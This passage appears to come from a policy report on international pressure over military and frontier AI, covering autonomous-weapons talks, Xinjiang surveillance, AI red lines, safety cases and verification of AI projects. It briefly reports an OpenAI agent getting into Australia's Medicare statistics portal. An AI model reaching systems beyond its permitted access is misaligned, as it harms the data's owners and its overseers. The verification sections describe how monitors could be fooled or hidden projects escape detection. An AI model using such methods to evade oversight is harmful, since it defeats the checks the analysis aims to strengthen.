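American and Chinese officials are therefore ineffective critics of each other's AI. President Trump took Chinese talk of AI safety as an attempt to hold America back, which is much the reaction Terman and Snyder would predict. A warning about an American system would probably carry more weight if it came from Britain or Japan, especially if American engineers were saying the same thing.

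### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. They wanted a treaty against weapons that, once switched on, choose and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. These weapons don't have to use AI, but AI makes them more capable and harder to predict. The campaign is the longest-running international attempt to limit military AI, and more than 300 organisations now belong to it. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and the Pope have all called for binding rules.

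#### The consensus rule

Governments took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members had already banned blinding lasers. Talks began in 2014. The CCW includes the main military powers, so any rule it produced would cover them. But all 128 parties have to agree to a decision, and a single government can stop what every other government wants. The parties have adopted no new law regulating a weapon for 30 years, according to the Guardian's account, relayed in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. (A protocol from 2003 deals with clearing up explosives after a war.)

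At the 2018 talks, 26 of the 88 participating countries spoke in favor of a ban, and Russia, the United States and Israel opposed one, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. The CCW holds a Review Conference every five years. The 2021 conference told the expert group to keep working but gave it no concrete goal, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

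Campaigners also went to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025).

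In October 2026 the assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States and Israel had joined the three earlier opponents, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among nine countries that abstained. None of these votes was binding, but they showed that few governments openly opposed negotiations. The United States' opposition was still a setback, because it has the strongest military.

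#### The expert text

By September 2025, 42 states had told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). But the group's task was only to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025).

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, shows some of the bargaining over a draft text. The chair had removed one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss but accepted the draft as a basis. Switzerland called the draft a minimum and warned against diluting it further. Russia described it as a step towards consensus,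 and the United States said its main remaining concern was whether the text stated existing law correctly. The chair moved the most disputed paragraphs, including those on the role of humans, to an informal meeting that evening.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But consensus required concessions. РБК-Україна reported that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike, which was close to the campaign's main demand.

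#### The Review Conference

The next Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Campaigners wanted it to give governments one year to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The United States suggested five years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

Russia stopped the conference from adopting its agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Its representative nonetheless promised the president of the conference "full, positive and constructive support". Russia had forced the annual meeting to proceed informally two years earlier with a similar objection, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). In 2026 the delegates again did much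 of their work informally and behind closed doors.

On Thursday Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, including to parts that had little to do with the main dispute, according to the Ukrainian site Інше ТВ's *Росія гальмує спробу ООН врегулювати питання «роботів-убивць» зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). On Friday the talks ran past their deadline and lost their room to another event. Delegates crowded round the Russian representative during a break, and 15 of them later talked quietly on a staircase. They reached a compromise early on Saturday, 21 November.

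The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law, the existing law of war, applies to autonomous weapons. It may add other measures, and it is supposed to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. According to Anews, the arguments over procedure also prevented the Review Conference from formally reviewing the convention, which was its purpose.

The result is better than in 2021, because governments now have a text to work from and a date, but it is much less than most of them wanted. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", even though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

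#### Who blocked what

Accounts of the week differ on which states obstructed the talks. The Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, but attributes most of the obstruction to Russia. The Reuters report *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times) names Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. An unnamed diplomat quoted in Diario Libre's *Se alarga la reunión de la ONU sobre "robots asesinos"* said that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations.

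These accounts fit together if opposing a binding treaty is kept separate from obstructing the meeting.

| | Vote in October 2026 | Conduct at the conference | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Held up the agenda over observers; made repeated objections and amendments | Opposed |
| United States | Against | Proposed five years of talks on a non-binding text, then looked for a compromise | Opposed |
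| Israel | Against | No account describes a particular act of obstruction | Opposed |

The Guardian's diplomatic sources likewise said that Russia deliberately stalled and did not act in good faith, while the Americans tried to find a statement everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's Romanian-language article *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. Much of this comes from unnamed diplomats describing closed meetings, so the details could be wrong. Russia's objection to the agenda is the best-documented part.

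A treaty mandate might have failed even if Russia hadn't blocked it. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. He was probably right. The Guardian lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, though another report says France proposed a mixture of binding and voluntary rules. When one country is willing to take the blame for blocking a mandate, the others don't have to reveal whether they would have vetoed it.

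#### Why governments refuse

Russia's foreign ministry said in 2018 that existing law was sufficient, and some delegates said the same in 2026. Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States argued that autonomy could save civilians by making attacks more accurate. A weapon that could recognise an ambulance and hold its fire would be better than an ordinary shell.

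Outsiders would need test results to judge that claim, and armies rarely publish them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also objects to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), that doing so is wrong however well the technology works. She also pointed out that a machine can't be held accountable for breaking the law.

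The military reason is probably the strongest. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has an advantage. An army that gave up this ability while its enemy kept it would suffer immediately. In the decision rule, r and F are both high. A treaty could lower r only if each side believed the other was complying, but the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update that no inspector would see.

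Some campaigners want to leave the CCW and negotiate a treaty among willing countries, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments can agree a treaty in 15 months. Diplomats warned in 2021 that such a treaty would be of little use if the countries making the weapons stayed out. Campaigners could reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among countries that don't sign, but it would be harder to stigmatise a weapon that looks exactly like a legal drone.

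#### Whether any army changed its plans

No government is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed an autonomous weapon because of this campaign. Belgium's parliament voted in 2018 to support a ban, but Belgium was not close to fielding such weapons. The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, before the campaign began. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

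The ICRC says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast, while KPBS reports that humans remain in control for now, though only remotely. The disagreement is partly over definitions and partly over facts, because there is often no public evidence of how much a person was involved in a given strike. This weakens outside pressure, since a government faces few consequences for breaking a norm if nobody can tell that it has done so.

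Ukraine's practice differs greatly from its diplomatic position. It was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one, yet its operators increasingly assign a task to a group of machines instead of piloting each one. Ukraine is fighting an invasion, and few governments in its position would do otherwise. РБК-Україна also reports that Ukrainian manufacturers expect a human to keep making the decision to strike.

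Keck and Sikkink judged campaigns by whether they got an issue onto the agenda and then changed what governments said, institutions' procedures, policy and behaviour. After 13 years this campaign has clearly got its issue onto the agenda and changed what governments say, and it has partly changed institutions' procedures. There is no good evidence that it has changed policy or behaviour, though it may have made some armies more cautious in ways they haven't disclosed.

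### Surveillance in Xinjiang

Critics of China's surveillance in Xinjiang could name one government and one system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collected data on residents and flagged people for investigation. In 2019, Human Rights Watch had a security firm reverse-engineer the platform's phone app. China was then holding perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. Hardly anyone in the region could protest safely, so the evidence came from relatives abroad, leaked documents and satellite images.

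In July 2019, 22 mostly Western countries criticised China in a letter to the UN Human Rights Council. Within days 37 others, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, sent a letter praising its record. In October the United States restricted exports to 20 police and related bodies in Xinjiang and eight technology companies, among them the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company SenseTime. The European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese officials in March 2021. China retaliated the same day against European politicians and researchers, and the European Parliament then froze an investment agreement that Beijing had wanted.

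The UN human rights office reported in August 2022 that China's detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Five weeks later the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, voted 19 to 17 against debating the issue. China had enough support on the council to block international pressure through it.

Conditions in Xinjiang changed. Chinese officials said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", and Associated Press reporters who visited in 2021 found fewer checkpoints and less razor wire. They also found many cameras, and many former detainees were by then in prison. Foreign pressure may have contributed to the closure of camps, but Beijing may also have relaxed security measures because it already had the control it wanted.

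The effect on suppliers is easier to see. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that Hikvision had ended contracts run by five Xinjiang subsidiaries that the United States had blacklisted. As with Google and Project Maven, the change in the company's conduct does not show that the government stopped the work.

Most of the system's harm came from its working as officials intended, so although the outside world learned a great deal from evidence of that harm, Beijing already knew most of it. The case also shows that governments can resist pressure for reasons other than a race. F was close to zero in Xinjiang, as it was for England's exam algorithm, but Chinese officials faced no domestic protests like those that made British ministers give way.

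### Australia and the Medicare breach

In 2026, Australia complained about an accident in which an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare statistics portal. Terman's research suggests that a close American ally with damage to its own computers has a good chance of being heard. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI rather than to the US government, which permits the company to operate.

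He had practical reasons for this. OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done and could change how its agents behaved. It also has customers in Australia, where serious privacy breaches can bring fines of A$50 million or more, though investigators had found no sign of one in this case. A dispute with Washington would have been riskier, because in August 2025 Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

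The approach got Australia an explanation. There is little to show that it also contributed to OpenAI's pause in training later that September.

A medium-sized country can probably persuade a foreign company to fix a specific fault, because the company has customers there and a reputation to protect. But the country needs others to join in if it wants to change what the company's home government allows. Albanese's support for the joint call by 22 leaders may therefore matter more in the long run than his calls to OpenAI, though the US government has shown no sign of accepting the leaders' requests.

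### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A year before the leaders' call, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* made a more definite request. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, with strong means of enforcing them. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and former leaders of Ireland and Italy.

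The organisers left the exact limits to negotiators but gave examples. One was a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which the United States and China had already accepted in principle. Others covered weapons that kill without meaningful human control, systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit permission.

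The coalition deliberately did not focus on extinction. One member told a disappointed reader that most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed if it had. "Losing meaningful human control" was more concrete and covered what would come before most of the worst outcomes. This is a reasonable compromise for a coalition that wants governments to listen, though another reader worried that leaving superintelligence out of the examples might make the subject seem less serious.

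Under the plan, governments would endorse initial limits at an AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them more clearly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing countries would start negotiating a treaty.

By late November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, governments had made no such agreement. The closest was the call by 22 leaders, which doesn't define its capability thresholds or start treaty negotiations. The proposed limit on autonomous weapons had an established forum and 13 years of campaigning, but governments have put off even deciding its legal form until 2028.

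The Geneva talks suggest that the organisers were too optimistic when they described red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states could agree. They had reasoned that every country wants to avoid a catastrophe. Delegates in Geneva could agree that existing law applied to autonomous weapons, but many resisted new rules that might restrict what their armies were building. Red lines may be easier to agree for abilities that no country wants its own systems to have, such as copying themselves without permission, though one reader complained that the wording of that red line was broad enough to cover harmless software already in use.

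Another reader objected to the organisers' use of the 1975 Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, because the Soviet Union had signed it and then secretly broken it. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had asked for verification because of it. They suggested that an outside inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, check AI companies.

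## Safety assurances and promises of restraint

An AI inspectorate would have to check two kinds of promises when governments press a state not to deploy a system. The state gives a safety assurance about the system, and the other governments give a coercive assurance in return for restraint.

A government can believe a claim about a system's safety and still doubt another state's promise of restraint. Chinese officials might accept that an American system had passed every test but expect the United States to use it against them. American officials who accepted that their own system was dangerous might still expect China to overtake them during a pause.

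### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and its armed forces use them for aircraft and weapons.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this drone will not leave the test range", and divides it into smaller claims: the drone can determine its position, its software turns it back at the boundary, and a separate device cuts the engine if the software fails. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as test flights or fault records. This lets critics attack a particular step instead of disputing whether the drone is "safe".

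*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, applies the safety case method to advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it had the chance. A fourth argument relies on the advice of other AI systems that have earned trust. Inability is the simplest argument to test, but it stops working as systems become more capable.

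A safety case can also be an empty exercise. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. A foreign government that read the safety case could easily have been reassured.

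How much an outside government can check depends on its access. If it has only the written safety argument, it can look for missing steps. If the developer sells the system to the public, foreign testers can test it themselves, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and fake the results. If the testers have a copy of the model, they can repeat the developer's experiments, but they can't tell whether the army is using the same version. Outsiders can therefore judge the safety argument more easily than they can confirm that it describes the system in use.

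### Why private promises are cheap talk

A private statement from an official is weaker evidence than a safety case. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A government that planned to misuse its system would make the same private promise as one that did not, so the listener learns little from it.

Patell and Guest think such talk still has some value, because officials who meet often can see whether the other side keeps emphasising the same goals, and because they need somewhere to negotiate stronger commitments. But a private promise may not even produce an agreed text. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, for example, the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differed.

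Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. A rival that expected such a threat might attack first. In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only that state knows which. An aggressive state would gain V by exploiting its lead. Before it has the lead, the state promises not to exploit it, and would lose m, for example in reputation, by breaking that promise.

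An aggressive state keeps a promise of restraint only if m is at least as large as V. If V is 100 and m is 30, it will make the promise, wait until it has the lead and then break its word. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not help, because the state has lost that money whether or not it later attacks. The expense cancels out of its decision, just as the loss from a disaster does in Tan's model of a race. An aggressive state also has more reason to pay than a restrained one, because it has more to gain from avoiding an early war.

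### Making a promise of restraint costly to break

The easiest way to raise m is to make the promise in public. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with overwhelming power might care less about what other countries think.

They therefore suggest adding several measures that are weak alone. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and could stop hiding AI-derived weapons from most of the legislators who normally oversee secret programmes. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter. One earlier bill covered only operations that involved members of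 the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a short attack carried out entirely by autonomous systems.

Patell and Guest also suggest much more ambitious measures, though they acknowledge that no American government is likely to accept any of them today. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that cannot fire until an enemy attacks, or arrange for key military data centres to lose power automatically after an American first strike.

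Nearly all these measures are vulnerable to shifts in power and changes in a government's aims. A deposit that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer, and that country might take its chips back by force. An election can also replace the people who made the promise, and those who stay in office may want more once they can get it.

Some measures could also alarm rivals. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, they might conclude that it had built something new. But if a rival is unsure whether AI will ever give the United States that much power, and whether the United States would abuse it, a modest improvement in trust could be enough to prevent an attack. This is the stronger part of Patell and Guest's argument, because in their own model little can be done about a state that others are already certain is aggressive.

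### The promise that has to accompany a threat

The American economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes "and if you stop I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) that severe and believable threats can fail because the target doesn't trust the promise that it will be spared if it complies. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), he notes that strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time. He attributes this to what he calls the assurance dilemma. Moving bombers closer or passing harsher sanctions makes a threat more convincing, but it also makes the target suspect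 that it will be punished whatever it does.

Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro similarly conclude in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that greater power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its assurances harder to believe. A reputation for restraint makes those assurances more credible.

States that apply pressure also have more than one aim. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions on Iraq should end if it met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Washington also wanted Saddam Hussein gone, so he had little to gain from cooperating further with inspectors. American chip controls likewise give China little reason to adopt safety measures, because no such measure would lift them.

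#### Libya

Libya is the best-known case of a government that accepted an assurance and later fell to those who gave it. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft and ships removed the nuclear equipment in 2004. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

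Bush administration officials said Libya gave up its weapons programs largely because the invasion of Iraq had frightened Gaddafi. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) that assurance also mattered, because Britain and the United States had persuaded him that they wanted to change his policies, not remove him. Both explanations are probably right, as Schelling's point that threats need assurances would suggest.

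In February 2011 Libyans rebelled, and Gaddafi's forces advanced on Benghazi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 deal was a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. NATO's bombing helped the rebels win, and they killed Gaddafi that October after an air strike hit his convoy.

The record doesn't support that charge. The promise held for more than seven years, and the intervention had nothing to do with the weapons. Libya had not fully kept its own side, since the new government found chemical weapons that Gaddafi had never declared. North Korea had already tested two bombs, so Libya's fate did not cause it to build one. But a ruler who wants to survive will notice that an assurance about one dispute did not protect Gaddafi in the next, when he had nothing left to bargain with.

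#### Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, reduced its stock of enriched uranium by 98% and accepted closer inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the six powers lifted nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016. Pauly treats the negotiations as evidence that assurance can make coercion work.

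The deal protected the powers against Iranian cheating much better than it protected Iran against theirs. Under the "snapback" rule, any of the powers could report a serious violation to the Security Council. UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and each of its five permanent members could veto that vote. Patell and Guest cite the rule as a precedent for automatic punishment. Iran had no equivalent and could only stop complying too if the United States broke the agreement.

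The US Senate had not approved the agreement as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in March 2015 that the next president could revoke it. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. He called the deal too weak, partly because some restrictions would expire and it did not cover missiles. Renewed American sanctions drove European companies out of Iran, so the remaining parties could not deliver the trade they had promised. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

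Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, two days before Iran's next scheduled round of talks with the United States. American aircraft struck Iran's nuclear sites nine days later. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions that August.

Later targets could reasonably learn to get their benefits early and to give up only what they can rebuild. Iran could respond in 2019 because it had kept its centrifuges and engineers, whereas Libya had sent its equipment abroad. Later targets could also learn that an American president's commitment may last only until the next election. Patell and Guest worry about this kind of change in aims, though here it happened without any change in American power.

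#### What a state that pauses AI would need

A government that delays an AI system is in a better position than Gaddafi was, because it keeps the model and the people who built it. If the other side breaks its promise, the government can deploy the next day, though it can't recover the lost time.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, they expect another country would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the United States and China enforced the halt elsewhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a halt, so they have no reason to exaggerate how quickly a pause would fail.

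Most of the governments now pressing the United States therefore cannot give it the assurance it needs most. Germany and Australia can promise not to punish American companies for slowing down, but only China can promise that Chinese companies will slow down too. Only China's promise would lower r, the chance of a rival going first, and it would need checking because the American government would not take Beijing's word for it.

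### When inspection threatens the inspected state

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why states often fail to agree on arms inspections. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may help an enemy attack it. An agreement is possible only when the state can safely show inspectors as much as they need to see. The paper argues that this condition is often not met, even when both sides would be better off with fewer weapons.

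In the 1990s, UN inspectors looking for hidden weapons in Iraq had to visit security and military sites run by the same organisations that protected Saddam Hussein from coups. American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations in December 1998, and the next month American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. Saddam had been hiding things from inspectors who could endanger him, and his secrecy convinced other governments that he still had the weapons.

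Inspection can give away more with AI than with missiles. A Soviet officer could let an American count a missile without handing it over, but anyone who can examine every part of a model can copy it. However, a computer can test a model and report only whether it passed, without showing the model to a human inspector.

### Six ways of checking large AI projects

Baker and colleagues use this advantage in a plan for verifying rules on large AI projects, which they define as those using thousands of advanced chips for months. Each state would declare its large computing clusters and how it used them. Inspectors would have to establish that the declarations were accurate, that the declared work obeyed the rules, that known clusters had done no other large projects, and that no large clusters were hidden. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these was hardest to verify, so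 the system would be only as reliable as that check.

The plan has six "layers", each of which could in principle do the whole job, so that one could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of the programs and data they used | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
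| Sensors | Power meters show how hard the chips worked, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Small projects can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | States spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

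The plan eases Coe and Vaynman's trade-off mainly through "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that the inspecting state would supply and guard inside a building controlled by the inspected state. The inspected state could load its model, let the inspectors' tests run and ensure that only a short result left the building. Neither side would have to trust the other's machines or reveal its own secrets.

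Much of this technology did not exist when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, and nobody had tested the rest against a determined state. Some of the existing technology is also insecure. In 2020, researchers, including a graduate student, broke a certified Intel security component. Replacing four million insecure AI chips might cost about $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but they work best when many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, whereas a company that automates much of its research may need far fewer people and so have fewer potential informants.

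### Guarantees built into hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal to build verification into the hardware. A sealed case would hold an AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip. The processor could sign statements about this activity, for example that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing. Opening the case would erase the secret signing key, so the processor could no longer sign statements. States could also set the processor to block forbidden work instead of only reporting it.

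Rival states would need to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an open design, joint supervision of factories and thorough tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of detecting tampering with 1,000 devices but only about a 10% chance of detecting tampering with 100, and stealing a model might require tampering with only one.

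Imperfect verification can still be useful. Using a simple model of an agreement between competing powers, Petrie and colleagues found that the agreement could last even if a party that cheated had up to a 75% chance of winning the race before others responded. This result requires that the parties see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without an agreement and value victory at no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power. The last condition is the most doubtful, since some leaders would value victory far more than that.

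Petrie and colleagues expect secure versions to take several years of work. Even then, the devices would detect computations but not their purpose. A chip used to search software for flaws could not detect whether its user meant to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie add that a chip might be unable to detect whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

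Neither plan would reliably detect a small project. This is a serious gap for military AI. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small models may be enough for narrow military tasks, and an army could train one on equipment below every threshold.

### A targeting model that needs human approval

Suppose a state says that its new model, which finds targets for armed drones, cannot make a weapon fire without a person's approval. A neighbouring rival wants to know whether to believe this, because an accidental strike could start a war.

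A safety case would divide the claim into at least four parts. The model's output must be able to reach the trigger only through the approval step. That step must accept approval only from an authorised person, so that the model can't forge it. The person must have enough time and information to refuse. Every drone in service must work this way, including in wartime.

The first two parts are ordinary engineering questions. The state could put a separate lock between the model and the weapon, and the lock would open only when it received a coded approval for a particular target. Certain nuclear weapons already have similar electronic locks, which prevent anyone from firing them without a code. Patell and Guest note, however, that those locks restrain individual soldiers but not the military as a whole, because the military holds the codes.

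The third part depends on how people behave, which no device can guarantee. Intelligence officers told +972 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender suggested before approving a strike. Such a system literally satisfies the claim that a person approves each strike, even if that person approves nearly everything. Records of how long operators took and how often they refused would be better evidence than a diagram of the lock that requires their approval.

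The state could offer the following evidence.

| Evidence | What the rival could reasonably believe | What disclosure would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A private statement | That the state wants to seem careful | Almost nothing |
| A published order requiring approval | That breaking the rule would embarrass the state and might expose officers to punishment | Some freedom to change the rule later |
| A demonstration in which the drone finds a target and waits | That at least one drone has the lock | Hints about its sensors and range |
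| Software and design documents | That the lock works as described, if the documents are genuine | Ways to deceive or disable the drone |
| Approval records | That people took time over decisions, if the records are complete | Past targets, tactics and the pace of operations |
| Sealed hardware and random inspections | That most inspected drones had the lock on that day | Numbers and locations, plus the risk of hidden spying devices |

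The evidence that would best support a state's safety assurance is usually the most dangerous to disclose. Even the assurance itself can reveal a weakness. If a state says its armed drones can't fire without remote approval, an enemy learns that it can disarm them by jamming their radio links. The state would then be under pressure to remove the restriction at the start of a war, just when its rival most needed the assurance.

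Sealed hardware would not remove that pressure. Aarne and Petrie call its use in military systems speculative, and they don't know how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip during a war. Inspections can also end at any moment, but Aarne and Petrie think verification could last if both sides wanted it and each could stop cooperating if the other did.

The rival should therefore not believe the claim as stated, because "cannot" covers every drone and every future war. It could believe a narrower claim, that the drones patrolling the border in peacetime wait for a person before firing and that the state would need time to change them all. The state could support this claim by allowing random checks of the locks on those drones alone, using a jointly approved tester that showed only pass or fail. The checks would reveal roughly how many drones the state kept at the border, but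 not how they recognise a target. If both sides accepted the same checks, each could treat a sudden refusal as a warning. An incident notice sent after a stray shot would also be easier to believe.

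## Confidence-building measures between governments

A confidence-building measure (CBM) obliges a government only to explain what it is doing or to behave predictably. For example, a government can tell a rival about an accident without admitting inspectors or giving up a weapon. Critics who apply pressure want a government to change its decision, and an arms treaty usually obliges it to give something up. A CBM requires less, so two states that both intend to keep deploying AI can still agree on one. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders feared a nuclear war that neither side intended.

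### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was having his replies read out on Moscow radio because it was faster. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. Each had to maintain the equipment on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The link carried text, not speech. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each side translated what it received.

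The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to Ioana Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the coast of Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

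This is good evidence that the line carried a useful message, but not that it prevented a war, because the Soviets might have done nothing anyway. In October 1973 the line was working, and the United States still put its forces on higher alert worldwide after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev threatened to send troops to the Middle East. The hotline agreement did not limit weapons, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

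The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 changed how American and Soviet captains operated day to day. Their warships often shadowed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and it banned them from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges. Each government normally had to give three to five days' notice of activities on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies met every year to review recent incidents.

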